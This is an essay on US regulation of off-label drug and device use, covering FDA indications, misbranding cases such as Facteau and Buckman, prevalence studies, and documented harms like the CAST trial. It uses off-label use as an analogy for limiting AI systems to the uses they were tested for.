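# Off-label use of drugs and medical devices as a precedent for limiting what AI systems are used for

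## How approval for a use works and whom it binds

Off-label use is the use of an approved drug or medical device for a condition, patient group, dose or method that its approved instructions do not cover. American doctors may lawfully prescribe this way and often do. *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* (Bodie, 2021), a briefing for the US Congress, gives estimates of the off-label share of prescriptions in doctors' offices that range from 12% to 38%. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that decides which drugs and devices companies may sell, examines the evidence only for the uses that a company asks it to approve. This raises the question of what keeps a product to the one use for which the company has proved it safe. Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence face the same question when they test an AI system for a single task and then release it to people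 who could try it on others.

American law puts nearly all the burden on the seller. A manufacturer may not market a drug for a use the FDA has not approved, but a doctor may prescribe it for that use.

### What the FDA approves

The FDA approves a drug for one or more *indications*, not for use in general. An indication is a disease or condition in a stated group of patients. The FDA also approves the text that must accompany the drug. It reviews the dose, packaging and manufacturing plan along with the trial results. According to Bodie, a company that later wants to change any of these must inform the FDA and usually needs its permission.

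The FDA judges whether a drug is safe for a particular use. Its page for patients, *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"*, defines a drug as safe when its benefits for that use outweigh its potential risks. By that definition, a drug that damages the kidneys might be safe for treating a fatal cancer but not a headache. The agency applied the same reasoning in *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025), a guidance document for manufacturers, where it wrote that evidence for one use "provides no guarantee of the effectiveness or safety of additional uses".

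The *label* is the approved text that states a product's indications, doses, warnings and instructions. For a modern prescription drug, it is written for doctors and has seventeen sections, including ones on side effects, clinical studies and advice for patients. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), every indication for an ordinary drug needs support from "adequate and well-controlled studies", and the manufacturer may not hint at other uses elsewhere in the label. If the evidence covers only some patients, such as those with mild disease, the label must include that limit.

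Off-label uses can appear on the label only as cautions. The FDA may require a warning when doctors commonly prescribe a drug for an unlisted condition and that use carries a significant risk. It may also require a statement that evidence is lacking when a use is common but most of the evidence is against it. Otherwise, the label gives no dose for an off-label use and no record of side effects in that kind of patient.

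To market a new drug, the manufacturer must file a new drug application demonstrating safety and effectiveness for each indication. To add an indication later, the manufacturer files a supplement supported by more clinical trials. Many manufacturers never do this because, according to the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive, the trials are long and costly, they may not succeed, and the drug is already on sale. Since doctors are free to prescribe a drug already on sale for other uses, a manufacturer can earn money from a new use without proving anything about it, as long as doctors adopt the use by themselves.

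Devices have their own routes to market, which the First Circuit described in *United States v. Facteau* (2023), a federal appeal over a sinus device. US law sorts devices into three classes by risk, and a new device starts by default in Class III, the riskiest. A Class III device needs *premarket approval*, a slow process in which the manufacturer must give the FDA "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. A manufacturer can avoid this process through *510(k) clearance* by showing that the new device is substantially equivalent to an eligible older one (the "predicate"). The two must have the same intended use, and they must match either in technology or in safety and effectiveness. Because clearance rests on this comparison, the manufacturer need not prove safety from the beginning. A further route, De Novo, is for devices of modest risk with no predicate.

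### Intended use and misbranding

A product's *intended use* is what its seller means it to be used for, and the FDA and the courts infer it from what the seller says and does. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses*, the evidence can include labels, advertisements, a sales representative's spoken remarks, the product's design, and the way the company distributes it. Since 2021, the rule has also specified that a company does not intend another use of its device merely because it knows that doctors use it for that purpose. The rule for drugs changed in almost the same way, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Finalizes Intended Use Regulations*, a law firm's comparison of the old and new wording.

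A company commits *misbranding* when it sells a product whose labeling is false or inadequate for its intended use. The U.S. Code lists many grounds for misbranding, including a lack of "adequate directions for use". The FDA regulation *Drugs; adequate directions for use* defines these as directions under which a layman can use a drug safely for its intended purposes. Prescription drugs are exempt from this standard, but only if the label gives doctors enough information about every use that the manufacturer promotes.

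Suppose a company advertises an epilepsy drug for back pain. The advertisement is evidence that the company intends the drug for back pain. The label gives directions only for epilepsy, and the company cannot add directions for back pain without FDA approval, because they would amount to a new indication. The drug therefore lacks adequate labeling for one of its intended uses, and the company breaks the law each time it ships a box, even though neither the pill nor the label has changed. It also breaks a separate rule against shipping a product for a use the FDA never approved.

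The manufacturer of a device with 510(k) clearance must notify the FDA again at least ninety days before marketing the device with a major change in intended use. If it doesn't, the device is misbranded and also "adulterated", a legal term that includes devices sold without the approval they need.

The sinus device in *Facteau* shows how a company can exploit the system. Acclarent, a manufacturer of ear, nose and throat devices, designed a small perforated balloon called Stratus to sit inside the sinuses and release a steroid, Kenalog, over about two weeks. Its engineers sized the pores to suit Kenalog's thickness. But the company asked the FDA to clear Stratus only as a spacer that would hold the sinus open after surgery and moisten it with saline, and the FDA did so in September 2006. Saline is much thinner than Kenalog and ran straight out of the pores. When Acclarent asked in 2007 to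 add "other therapeutic agent" to the instructions, the FDA refused and told the company to submit a new application. Acclarent never completed the studies it needed for one, and from 2008 it marketed Stratus for use with Kenalog anyway.

A jury convicted the chief executive and the head of sales of misdemeanors that do not require proof of intent to deceive, and the court fined them $1 million and $500,000 respectively. The First Circuit upheld the verdicts and rejected the argument that the right to free speech protected the promotion. American courts have disputed that question since 1998. The scheme was possible because the FDA, when it reviews a new device for clearance, judges the intended use solely from the label that the manufacturer proposes, and looks at the company's wider conduct only after sales begin. The case shows that the label a company requests may have little to do with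 the use it has in mind, though one case cannot establish how often this happens.

### Why the prescriber stays free

The offences in the U.S. Code's *Prohibited acts* are commercial acts, such as shipping a misbranded product or receiving one and passing it on. Prescribing an approved drug for another disease is not such an act, and Congress did not restrict it. For devices, Congress made this explicit in the U.S. Code's *Practice of medicine* (2024), a section that dates from 1997. Under it, nothing in the federal drug and device law limits a practitioner's authority to use a lawfully marketed device on a patient "for any condition or disease". The section preserves the ban on promoting unapproved uses and the FDA's existing powers to restrict the sale of a device.

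That section does not mention drugs. Doctors are free to prescribe drugs off-label because the FDA regulates the drug and its manufacturer, while each state regulates its own clinicians and pharmacies. The FDA can attach conditions to the prescribing and dispensing of certain dangerous drugs, so ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, slightly overstates the case when it writes that the agency has no authority to allow or disallow off-label use.

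British regulators address the user more directly. In *Off-label use of a medical device*, updated in 2023, the UK's medicines and devices agency (MHRA) tells users to follow the manufacturer's instructions. Anyone who departs from them without the manufacturer's approval does so at their own risk, and they or their employer could face claims from injured patients. If no suitable device exists, the user must weigh the risks, tell the patient and make a note in the patient's records. The agency cites cases of harm, including one in which a clinician put a tube meant for veins into an artery and a piece of it stayed in the patient. The guidance still contains no general ban on off-label use and leaves the decision to the user.

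### A seizure drug prescribed for pain

Gabapentin is an epilepsy drug whose label covers seizures and the nerve pain that can linger after shingles. Doctors also widely prescribe it for a use the label does not cover, nerve pain caused by diabetes, which a patient may feel as burning in both feet.

The manufacturer may advertise and ship gabapentin for seizures and for pain after shingles, but it may not advertise the drug for diabetic nerve pain. It may run trials in diabetic patients, ask the FDA to add that indication, and keep selling gabapentin after learning from its sales figures that many diabetic patients take it. Sending doctors published research on the unapproved use falls between what is allowed and what is prohibited. In its 2025 guidance, the FDA committed not to treat such mailings alone as evidence of a new intended use, provided that the company adds the recommended disclosures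 and the material is truthful. The guidance is final but marked "not for current implementation" (FDA, 2025) until the White House budget office decides on the guidance's paperwork requirements.

The sales representative speaks for the manufacturer and works under the same limits. If the representative tells the doctor that gabapentin works very well for diabetic foot pain, prosecutors can use the statement as evidence of the company's intent, just as they could use a printed advertisement. The representative may also be personally liable, because the U.S. Code covers people who cause a prohibited act as well as those who commit it.

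A doctor may prescribe gabapentin off-label for burning feet, at whatever dose seems medically right, without asking or telling the FDA. Federal law imposes no general duty to tell the patient that the use is off-label. Bodie listed disclosure to patients among the measures Congress might consider. The doctor still answers to the state licensing board and, if the patient is harmed, may face a malpractice suit.

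The pharmacist, whom the state also regulates, is allowed to fill an off-label prescription. A prescription commonly names the patient, the drug and the dose but not the disease, so the pharmacist may have no way of knowing that the use is off-label.

The insurer may refuse to pay for the drug. This does not make the prescription unlawful, though a patient who cannot afford the drug may go without it. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, covers uses that the FDA has approved and uses supported by certain compendia, reference works that list what each drug is good for. In some cases it accepts evidence from medical journals instead of support in a compendium.

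Of these five parties, only the manufacturer and its representative risk breaking federal drug law by recommending gabapentin for diabetic pain.

### Contraindicated uses, unapproved products and research

A *contraindication* is a situation in which the label warns against using the drug because the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit. The FDA allows only known hazards, not theoretical ones, in this part of the label, so for a contraindicated use there is evidence of harm. The label doesn't mention most off-label uses, and the evidence about them elsewhere may be strong, weak or missing.

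A prescription can be both off-label and contraindicated. Bodie listed prescribing fentanyl, a very strong opioid, to patients without a tolerance to opioids as a common off-label use. The labels of those fentanyl products list use in such patients as a contraindication. Federal law generally does not forbid a doctor to write even this prescription, but it would be much harder to defend in a malpractice case.

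An unapproved product is one that needs the FDA's permission but has not received it for any use. The manufacturer ordinarily may not sell it at all, and doctors' freedom to use products off-label covers only those lawfully on the market. As the First Circuit noted, once a device is cleared for one intended use, doctors may use it for others. The first approval is therefore worth far more to a manufacturer than the approved use alone.

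A company that runs a trial must follow the rules on experiments because it is gathering knowledge, whereas a doctor who prescribes off-label is treating one patient. Acclarent had to halt its clinical study of Stratus with Kenalog in December 2007, when the FDA found that the study posed a significant risk to participants. Yet once Stratus was on sale, a surgeon could lawfully fill it with Kenalog for a patient who was not in a study.

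### Narrowly assured AI systems

The developers of a *narrowly assured AI system* have tested it, and argued that it is safe, only for a stated task, setting and group of users. For example, a program might examine chest X-rays of adults in emergency departments for signs of a collapsed lung. Its developers can collect such X-rays from several hospitals, compare the program's answers with those of specialists, and count the misses and false alarms. Their safety claim then resembles an indication. Using the program on children, or to look for tumours, would be *out-of-scope use*, the counterpart of off-label use.

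Limiting a safety claim to specific uses reduces the testing required. A *general-purpose model*, an AI model that can do many tasks, including ones its maker never tested, comes with no list of uses to test. Even twenty tasks in five settings with four groups of users make 400 combinations, and good results in one don't guarantee good results in another. Developers who promise safety for a single combination can test it thoroughly without testing the other 399.

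Narrower testing is safe only if people keep to the tested combination. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 uses within its scope and ten times as often outside it, and that one use in five is out of scope. Then 1,000 uses produce an average of 0.8 serious mistakes within the scope and 2 outside it. The overall rate is almost three times the one in the test report, and most of the serious mistakes come from the fifth of uses that nobody tested. A real system might do just as well on its untested tasks, but its developers would have no evidence either way. Their case for safety therefore depends on a *use limit*, meaning any rule or technical measure that keeps a product within its approved uses.

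## 1938 to 1997: doctors are left free to go beyond the label

Congress has never set a general limit on the uses for which doctors may prescribe drugs. Between 1938 and 1976 it gave the FDA increasing control over what manufacturers could sell and what they had to prove first, but each law left the choice of treatment to the doctor. In 1997 it wrote doctors' freedom to make that choice into statute for devices.

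### Safety in 1938, effectiveness in 1962

In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred Americans. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required a manufacturer to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked, before selling it. If the FDA didn't object by the deadline, the manufacturer's application took effect automatically.

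Congress tightened the law in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly outside the United States, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The FDA now had to actively approve each new drug, and the manufacturer had to prove that the drug was not only safe but also effective for particular uses. The FDA's *Drug Repurposing for Unmet Medical Needs* (2026) restates the statutory test, which is whether the drug works "under the conditions of use prescribed, recommended, or suggested in the labeling". So from 1962, if a use was missing from a new drug's label, no company had proved to the FDA that the drug worked for that use.

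### The rule the FDA proposed in 1972

By 1972 doctors were widely prescribing certain drugs for conditions the labels did not mention, and some feared that departing from a label would expose them to malpractice suits. The FDA proposed a rule to settle the matter and published it, with its reasoning, in the Federal Register (1972), the government's daily record of rules and notices.

Part of the reasoning was that the ban on unapproved new drugs applied only when someone shipped a drug across state lines. A federal appeals court had ruled in 1946 that the 1938 Act did not cover violations that occurred after shipment, while a seller was holding the goods. Congress amended the Act in 1948 to apply the misbranding and adulteration rules after shipment, but it did not extend the new-drug rules in the same way. So once a drug had lawfully reached a local pharmacy, a doctor could prescribe a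 different dose or use it for a different disease without telling the FDA. Under the proposed rule, a doctor would have had to file a research plan with the agency before ordering a shipment specifically for an unapproved use, but not before prescribing the same drug for the same use from the pharmacy's existing stock.

The FDA also relied on Congress's intent. It wrote that the debates on both laws included repeated statements that the agency was not to interfere with medical practice. Congress, it said, had "declined to provide any legislative restrictions upon the medical profession" and had left injured patients to sue for malpractice. But the FDA thought it "equally clear" that Congress wanted the agency to decide which drugs doctors could choose from and what information the labels gave. The doctor would then make the final choice, using the label and any other adequate scientific data.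 A label could serve as evidence in a malpractice case, but the FDA did not intend labels to make doctors liable for departing from them.

The proposal would also have "obligated" the FDA to take at least one of eight steps if an off-label use might endanger patients or might benefit them. The agency could add a warning to the label, or require the manufacturer to hand over its data or sponsor trials. If the evidence was good enough, it could add the new use to the label. It could also restrict the drug to certain pharmacies or to doctors with certain qualifications, and as a last resort it could revoke the approval.

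The FDA never made the rule final, but it did adopt the part that protected doctors. Since 1987, its regulations on experimental drugs have exempted doctors who use an approved drug for an unlisted condition in the practice of medicine. The agency dropped the proposed duty to respond when an off-label use looked dangerous or promising. It later gained several of the eight powers by other routes, including the power to restrict a drug's supply, but it has no general duty to use them whenever doctors take up a new use.

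The FDA's tone also softened. In 1972 it had advised doctors to regard off-label prescribing as "investigational", or experimental, and suggested that they report the results. The FDA's *Citizen Petition Regarding the Food and Drug Administration's Policy on Promotion* (1994) quotes what the agency told doctors in 1982 in its Drug Bulletin, a newsletter for health professionals. The agency confirmed that they could prescribe an approved drug for uses and patients outside its label. It added that such uses "may be appropriate and rational in certain circumstances", and that valid new uses often begin with chance observations by doctors, which trials later confirm. The FDA also corrected its own wording, calling "unlabeled" more precise than "unapproved".

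### The case for leaving doctors free

The Bulletin argued that medicine moves faster than labels. In one European case, the delay was 45 years. *On-Label or Off-Label?* (Verbaanderd, Rooman and colleagues, 2020), a review of old drugs with new uses in cancer, describes mitotane, which doctors in Europe have given for a cancer of the adrenal gland since 1959. Regulators authorised it in 2004 through the European procedure for long-established medicines, based on 220 published studies.

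More than 10,000 rare diseases exist and most have no approved treatment, Mitra Ahadpour, an FDA official, said at a public meeting in August 2026. The transcript is *Drug Repurposing* (2026), from the Reagan-Udall Foundation, a non-profit that Congress created to support the FDA. If doctors had to follow labels strictly, they could offer most patients with rare diseases only treatments meant for something else, such as pain relief.

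Children present a similar difficulty, because manufacturers have traditionally tested drugs on adults. In 2014 the American Academy of Pediatrics told its members that off-label use based on sound evidence or expert judgment is "neither incorrect nor investigational". This contrasts directly with the FDA's 1972 advice. Congress has tried to increase testing by giving manufacturers extra time without competition if they study their drugs in children at the FDA's request. That time is added to the protection a drug already has, so manufacturers have little incentive to study a drug whose protection has run out.

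These are good arguments for allowing off-label uses that have evidence behind them or are a patient's only option. But doctors' freedom is much broader than that. They may lawfully prescribe a drug for a use with 220 studies behind it or with none, and nobody at the FDA has to judge whether the evidence supports the use.

### Devices and the Supreme Court

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 introduced review before sale for medical devices, along with the three risk classes and the 510(k) route. Congress let the FDA restrict how companies sold and distributed a device and who could use it, but again protected doctors by barring the agency from excluding practitioners merely because they lacked specialist board certification.

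In its 1994 notice, the FDA wrote that it did not intervene in unapproved uses of devices unless they raised a significant public health concern or put the patient at significant risk. In 1997, Congress enacted the clause that protects practitioners' use of devices, now section 396 of title 21 of the U.S. Code. The only condition it places on practitioners is that the use occur within "a legitimate health care practitioner-patient relationship", and it makes no exception for uses that put the patient at serious risk.

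The Supreme Court accepted this arrangement in *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001). Surgeons had put bone screws into the spines of patients who later sued over their injuries. The manufacturer, AcroMed, had twice failed to get the device cleared for use in the spine. It then worked with a consultant, Buckman, to split the device into its parts and apply to sell them for the long bones of the arms and legs. The FDA cleared them in 1986. The patients argued that Buckman had deceived the agency about the real purpose, much as Acclarent would later seek clearance for its sinus device as a mere spacer.

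The Court ruled that federal law blocked the claim, because dealing with fraud on the FDA was the agency's own job. It called off-label use an "accepted and necessary corollary" of the FDA's mission to regulate devices without directly interfering with medicine. It also worried that such lawsuits would discourage companies from seeking clearance for devices with useful off-label applications. The justices were describing the system Congress had built and did not hold that the Constitution protects off-label prescribing, so Congress could presumably still restrict it.

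A later dispute concerned whether the FDA may even advise against an off-label use. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the agency posted on social media to discourage people from taking ivermectin, a drug for parasites, against the virus. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed doctors to pursue a claim that the posts exceeded the FDA's authority, according to *The FDA, Pharmaceutical Regulation, and the Constitution*, a casebook update from UNLV's law school.

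### Why nobody pays to update the label

While a drug is under patent, its maker can often profit from adding an indication. Verbaanderd and colleagues give the example of paclitaxel, a breast cancer drug that later gained indications for lung and pancreatic cancer. Once the patent expires, other companies can sell the same drug, so the company that pays for a trial shares the benefit with all of them.

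Suppose, with invented figures, that ten companies have equal shares of the market for an old drug. A $20 million trial would lead to a new indication and raise their combined profits by $50 million. A company that paid for the trial would earn an extra $5 million and so lose $15 million overall, while its nine rivals would each gain $5 million without paying anything. No single company has a reason to run the trial, even though it would earn the ten companies together more than it costs.

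A company that already profits from off-label prescriptions may lose money by applying to add the new use to the label. Verbaanderd and colleagues point out that a new indication can lead some European governments to renegotiate the drug's price downwards. In 2019, the European Medicines Agency's fees started at €291,800 for a new marketing authorisation and €87,600 for extending an existing one, excluding the cost of any trials.

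Academics do much of this research instead. The same review counted more than 280 non-cancer drugs with possible uses against cancer, about 70 of them in late-stage trials, and over 95% of those trials had a non-commercial sponsor. But European rules let only the company that holds a drug's authorisation add an indication to it. A university with good results would have to either persuade that company to apply or seek a new authorisation itself, and few have the money or expertise for that.

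European lawmakers have offered companies rewards for studying old drugs, with little success. A company that carries out significant studies on a new use of a well-established drug can get one year of exclusive rights over its data. By June 2017, no drug approved through the central European procedure had earned this. A more generous scheme gives ten years of protection to old drugs developed specifically for children. It had produced six authorisations by October 2019, although researchers had proposed more than 100 candidates. Exclusivity seems to be a weak incentive when doctors can prescribe the cheap original.

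Another obstacle in the United States is that a generic drug, meaning a copy sold after the patent expires, must normally carry the same label as the brand-name original. If the original manufacturer leaves the market, the makers of the copies have little reason or freedom to change the label.

### The FDA's 2026 inquiry into old drugs

In May 2026 the FDA asked the public for help with *repurposing*, the search for new uses for approved drugs. It was mainly interested in drugs for which no company seemed likely to apply for a new indication. It asked which diseases and drugs to prioritize, what obstacles repurposing faced, and how it could collect data on off-label use, but it did not offer to lower its standard of proof.

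The agency received 608 comments, or 547 after it removed near-duplicates. At the August meeting, agency official Caroline Huang gave a preliminary count of 132 distinct drug-disease pairs. Ketamine, an anaesthetic that some doctors prescribe for depression, appeared in about 40% of the comments. Some of those comments came from organised campaigns, including one by a company called Ember Health. Huang cautioned that the number of comments would not determine whether a drug had enough evidence. Respondents named a lack of commercial incentives, uncertainty about the FDA's procedures and gaps in the evidence as barriers. They also complained that insurers often refuse to pay for off-label uses, so patients may not get a drug even when their doctor is free to prescribe it.

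The National Health Council (2026), an association of patient organisations and other health groups, wrote that labels can fall behind good practice when no manufacturer has enough reason to apply for a change. It wanted the FDA to look for such cases but keep its evidence standards, and warned that well-funded patient groups could crowd out others in an open call for nominations. Industry and patient groups also urged the FDA to stay within its existing powers and avoid discouraging investment, according to *Drug repurposing*, a report by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Duke-Margolis, a health policy centre, asked for a more fundamental change, a new legal route by which researchers and charities, not just manufacturers, could seek a label change. *FDA should take a more active role in updating drug labels*, an article in the biotechnology publication BioCentury, makes a similar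 case and blames a system "built for commercial sponsors". REMEDi4ALL (2026), an EU-funded research project, has catalogued 59 policy mechanisms that could help.

The FDA has two main tools for updating the labels of old drugs, and both are slow. Under Project Renewal, its cancer specialists review the published evidence on an old drug, then invite the manufacturer to apply for an updated label. The scheme had updated three drugs' labels by 2026. It depends on companies volunteering, according to an FDA presentation in the Reagan-Udall Foundation's meeting slides (2026). The other tool is a law known as MODERN, which Congress passed in December 2020. It lets the FDA require label changes for certain generics when the original drug has left the market for reasons unrelated to safety or effectiveness and no patents remain. One ground for a change is that the label omits an accepted medical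 use, though that use must still meet the normal standard of evidence. The FDA did not make its first label change under the law until June 2026.

Finding candidates is much quicker. Every Cure, a non-profit that uses AI to match existing drugs with diseases, told the same meeting that it was reviewing 500 to 1,000 new possibilities a month and had 14 active programmes. Most of the possibilities will presumably fail, but a doctor who hears of a promising one can prescribe the drug long before anyone has tested it properly or changed the label.

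## 1989 to 2026: how common off-label use is and what it does to patients

Most off-label prescriptions in ordinary outpatient care lack strong evidence. Patients who take a drug off-label stop it because of side effects more often than patients who take it for an approved use, but researchers can't say how much of the difference comes from the off-label use.

### Counting off-label prescriptions

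*Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) gives the best-known American estimate. It uses a commercial survey from 2001 in which about 3,500 doctors reported on the patients they treated over two consecutive working days each quarter. The researchers took the 100 most-used drugs and a random sample of 60 other common ones, then checked each pairing of drug and diagnosis against the FDA label. About 150 million of 725 million prescriptions, or 21%, were off-label.

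They also checked whether a standard drug compendium rated the evidence for each off-label use as at least good. That rating required controlled trials or rigorous clinical observation, according to Dartmouth Medical School's *Doctors Widely Prescribe Drugs For Uses Not Approved by the FDA* (2006), a press release from the lead author's university. By this test, 73% of the off-label prescriptions had little or no scientific support. Some of those uses may have worked well, since the test assessed only the evidence for them.

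The off-label rate varied widely between types of drug. It was 46% for epilepsy drugs and for heart drugs other than those for blood pressure and cholesterol, and 42% for asthma drugs. The strength of the evidence also varied, according to *One of every five medications approved for certain diagnoses*, a summary from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which helped to pay for the study. About 96% of off-label prescriptions for psychiatric drugs had little or no support, as did 89% of those for allergy drugs. Diabetes drugs were the only type for which supported off-label uses outnumbered unsupported ones.

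Gabapentin had the highest rate of off-label use of any drug, at 83%. Good evidence supported some of its unapproved uses, including certain diabetic conditions, but doctors also commonly prescribed it for bipolar disorder and chronic pain without such evidence.

The measured rate of off-label use depends heavily on the definition. Blankart and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, studied 1.6 million prescriptions that American households reported between 2016 and 2021. When they compared the label only with the condition the household linked to the prescription, 44% of prescriptions were off-label. When they accepted a match with any condition the patient had, the figure fell to 25%. The first method overcounts off-label use if people misreport why they take a drug. The second undercounts it because, for example, gabapentin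 taken for back pain would count as on-label if the patient also had epilepsy.

On the looser definition, a third of prescriptions were off-label for drugs approved between 1941 and 1978, compared with a low of 16% for drugs approved from 1979 to 1991 and 26% for those approved since 1998. If nobody pays to update old labels, that could explain the high share for the oldest drugs, but not why the share was higher for drugs approved since 1998 than for those approved from 1979 to 1991.

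It is hard to tell whether off-label prescribing has grown. Blankart and Lichtenberg cite work by Bradford and colleagues that put the off-label share in the United States at 29.9% in 1993 and 38.3% in 2008. Blankart and Lichtenberg's own figures are lower and fell from 27% in 2016 to 22% in 2021. The two teams used different surveys and methods, which could account for the gap.

### Children, cancer and psychiatry

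Children in hospital receive many more drugs off-label than adult outpatients do. *Off‑label and unapproved pediatric drug utilization*, a meta-analysis of studies from six continents, found that 46% of prescriptions for hospitalised children were off-label. Rates varied so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to any one hospital. *Off-Label Prescribing in Pediatric Population*, a review of work from 2012 to 2022, found rates from 3.3% in one Italian study outside the clinic to 94% in an Irish intensive care unit for newborns. The sickest and youngest patients are the hardest to enrol in trials, so they have the fewest approved drugs.

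Cancer specialists also depend heavily on off-label drugs. In 1991 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that a third of cancer prescriptions were off-label and that 56% of patients had received at least one. *Assessing the FDA via the Anomaly of Off-Label Drug Prescribing* (Tabarrok, 2000) reports these figures and a survey of AIDS patients in which 40% of all drug use was off-label. *Off-Label Medication* (Rusz, Ősz and colleagues, 2021) cites more recent studies that put the share in cancer at about half. A drug for one tumour often has a plausible effect on another, and a patient with no other options may reasonably try a treatment that is unlikely to work.

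The figures for psychiatry look lower, partly because of how researchers collected them. *Patterns and predictors of off-label prescription of psychiatric drugs* (Vijay, Becker and Ross, 2018) found off-label prescribing in 12.9% of American visits for long-term psychiatric care in 2012 and 2013. The rate was 17.6% for stimulants, 17.4% for antipsychotics, 11.8% for antidepressants and 6.7% for anti-anxiety drugs. To keep the estimate cautious, the researchers excluded patients with more than one diagnosis and generally counted a visit as on-label if at least one of the prescribed drugs was approved for the patient's condition.

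Off-label rates for individual drugs can be far higher. Trazodone is approved only for depression, but American doctors widely prescribe it for insomnia and anxiety. Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe (2025) estimated in *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* that at least 85% of the roughly 24 million trazodone prescriptions filled in 2019 were off-label.

Some off-label choices depart very little from the label. Escitalopram is approved for generalised anxiety disorder and citalopram is not, although escitalopram is one of the two mirror-image molecules that make up citalopram. A doctor who prescribes citalopram for anxiety takes a much smaller risk than one who prescribes an epilepsy drug for bipolar disorder, yet each counts as one off-label prescription.

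### Side effects in Quebec and in children's hospitals

The largest study of harm to adults comes from Quebec, where some primary care clinics used an electronic record that required doctors to enter why they wrote each new prescription and why they stopped it. Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues (2016), in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events*, followed 46,021 patients who received 151,305 new prescriptions between 2005 and 2009. They counted an adverse event when a doctor stopped a drug because of a side effect, which happened 3,484 times.

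Doctors prescribed off-label in 11.8% of cases, and 80.9% of those prescriptions lacked strong evidence, according to *Off-label prescriptions frequently cause adverse events*, The Hospitalist's news report on the study. Strong evidence meant at least one randomised controlled trial. The ratios in the table compare each group with on-label use, after adjusting for differences between patients and drugs, such as age, sex, other illnesses and the number of medicines.

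| Type of use | Adverse events per 10,000 person-months | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| On-label | 12.5 | 1 (baseline) |
| All off-label | 19.7 | 1.44 (1.30–1.60) |
| Off-label with strong evidence | 13.2 | 1.10 (0.88–1.38) |
| Off-label without strong evidence | 21.7 | 1.54 (1.37–1.72) |

The difference between the on-label rate of 12.5 and the off-label rate of 19.7 is about one extra adverse event for every 115 years of treatment. Since only about one prescription in eight was off-label, the overall rate was 13.2, about 6% above the on-label rate. Taking many drugs carried a larger risk. Patients on eight or more had over five times the risk of those on one or two, according to *BEWARE*, a statement from McGill University, the researchers' institution.

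These figures don't prove that off-label use caused the extra side effects. Doctors may turn to an off-label drug after the approved ones have failed, as Eguale and colleagues acknowledged, and a patient who reacted badly to two approved drugs may well react badly to any third drug. A doctor trying something unproven may also be quicker to stop it. Statistical adjustment can correct only for what is in the records, which may not have shown how hard a patient was to treat.

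Splitting off-label use by strength of evidence partly answers this objection. If off-label patients were just more fragile, those taking well-supported off-label drugs should also have had more side effects, but their rate was close to the on-label rate. That group was small, though, and its true risk could be up to 38% higher than for on-label use. Patients who take an unsupported drug may also have already tried the supported ones.

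It is also unclear whether patients who receive drugs off-label are sicker to begin with. In Quebec, sicker patients were less likely to receive drugs off-label. Blankart and Lichtenberg found the opposite in the United States, where people with more off-label prescriptions had worse health and higher medical costs. They call their results conditional correlations, not causal effects, because poor health can lead to off-label prescribing as easily as it can result from it.

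Research on children is similarly divided. *Adverse drug reactions and off-label and unlicensed medicines in children* found that, in one children's hospital, the odds that a medicine was implicated in an adverse reaction were 2.25 times as high if it was off-label or unlicensed. Much of the danger seems to have come from taking many drugs at once, since each additional authorised medicine raised a child's risk by about 20%, compared with about 30% for each additional off-label or unlicensed one. *Safety of Off-Label Pharmacological Treatment in Pediatric Neuropsychiatric Disorders* found no difference among children with epilepsy and psychiatric disorders at an Italian hospital, where 13.0% of off-label prescriptions and 13.4% of on-label ones led to a reaction. Rusz and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that found no significant difference in children.

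All of these studies look for side effects that a doctor can recognise in an individual patient. They would miss a drug that does nothing, or a drug that slightly raises the risk of a heart attack in people already prone to one.

### Accepted uses that turned out to be dangerous

In the 1980s, many heart specialists believed that suppressing irregular heartbeats after a heart attack would save lives. The FDA approved flecainide in 1985 and encainide in 1986 for irregular rhythms that were life-threatening or caused symptoms. Doctors also gave these drugs to heart attack survivors whose irregular heartbeats caused no symptoms, although, according to the labels, nobody had tested the drugs in people who had just had a heart attack.

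In 1987 the National Institutes of Health began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test whether such patients lived longer on the drugs than on a placebo. It stopped this part of the trial in 1989, after two years instead of the planned three, because the risk of death was 2.5 times as high in the treated group. About 800,000 people were taking these or closely related drugs at the time, and one estimate put the extra deaths in the tens of thousands. The FDA's 2017 memorandum on its limits on company speech, *Public Health Interests and First Amendment Considerations Related to Manufacturer Communications*, presents CAST as a leading example of off-label harm.

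Tabarrok disputes the FDA's account. He argues that few doctors prescribed the drugs to patients without symptoms, and that the drugs caused excess deaths even in most approved uses. The FDA had approved them because they suppressed irregular beats, without evidence that this helped patients live longer, so he is right that approval rested on the same untested assumption as the off-label use. CAST is still good evidence that doctors can't reliably detect such harm by observing their own patients. Heart attack survivors often die even without the drugs, so a doctor with no comparison group couldn't tell which deaths the drugs had caused.

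The FDA's memorandum describes three more cases in which a common off-label use later proved harmful in controlled trials:

- Doctors gave drugs that stimulate red blood cell production to cancer patients whose anaemia came from the cancer itself, not from chemotherapy. Trials found that cancer patients on these drugs died sooner.
- Doctors gave newer antipsychotics to elderly people with dementia to control their behaviour. Trials found more deaths, mainly from heart disease and infections.
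- Doctors prescribed the hormone combination Prempro to older women in the hope of preventing heart disease. A large government trial found more heart attacks, strokes and breast cancers, and ended after five years instead of eight.

The anaemia case also casts some doubt on how Radley and colleagues measured scientific support. One of the compendia that federal health programmes relied on had listed that use as medically accepted, so a favourable entry did not guarantee safety. But the FDA was looking for examples of harm, so its list can't show how many accepted off-label uses turned out well when they were eventually tested.

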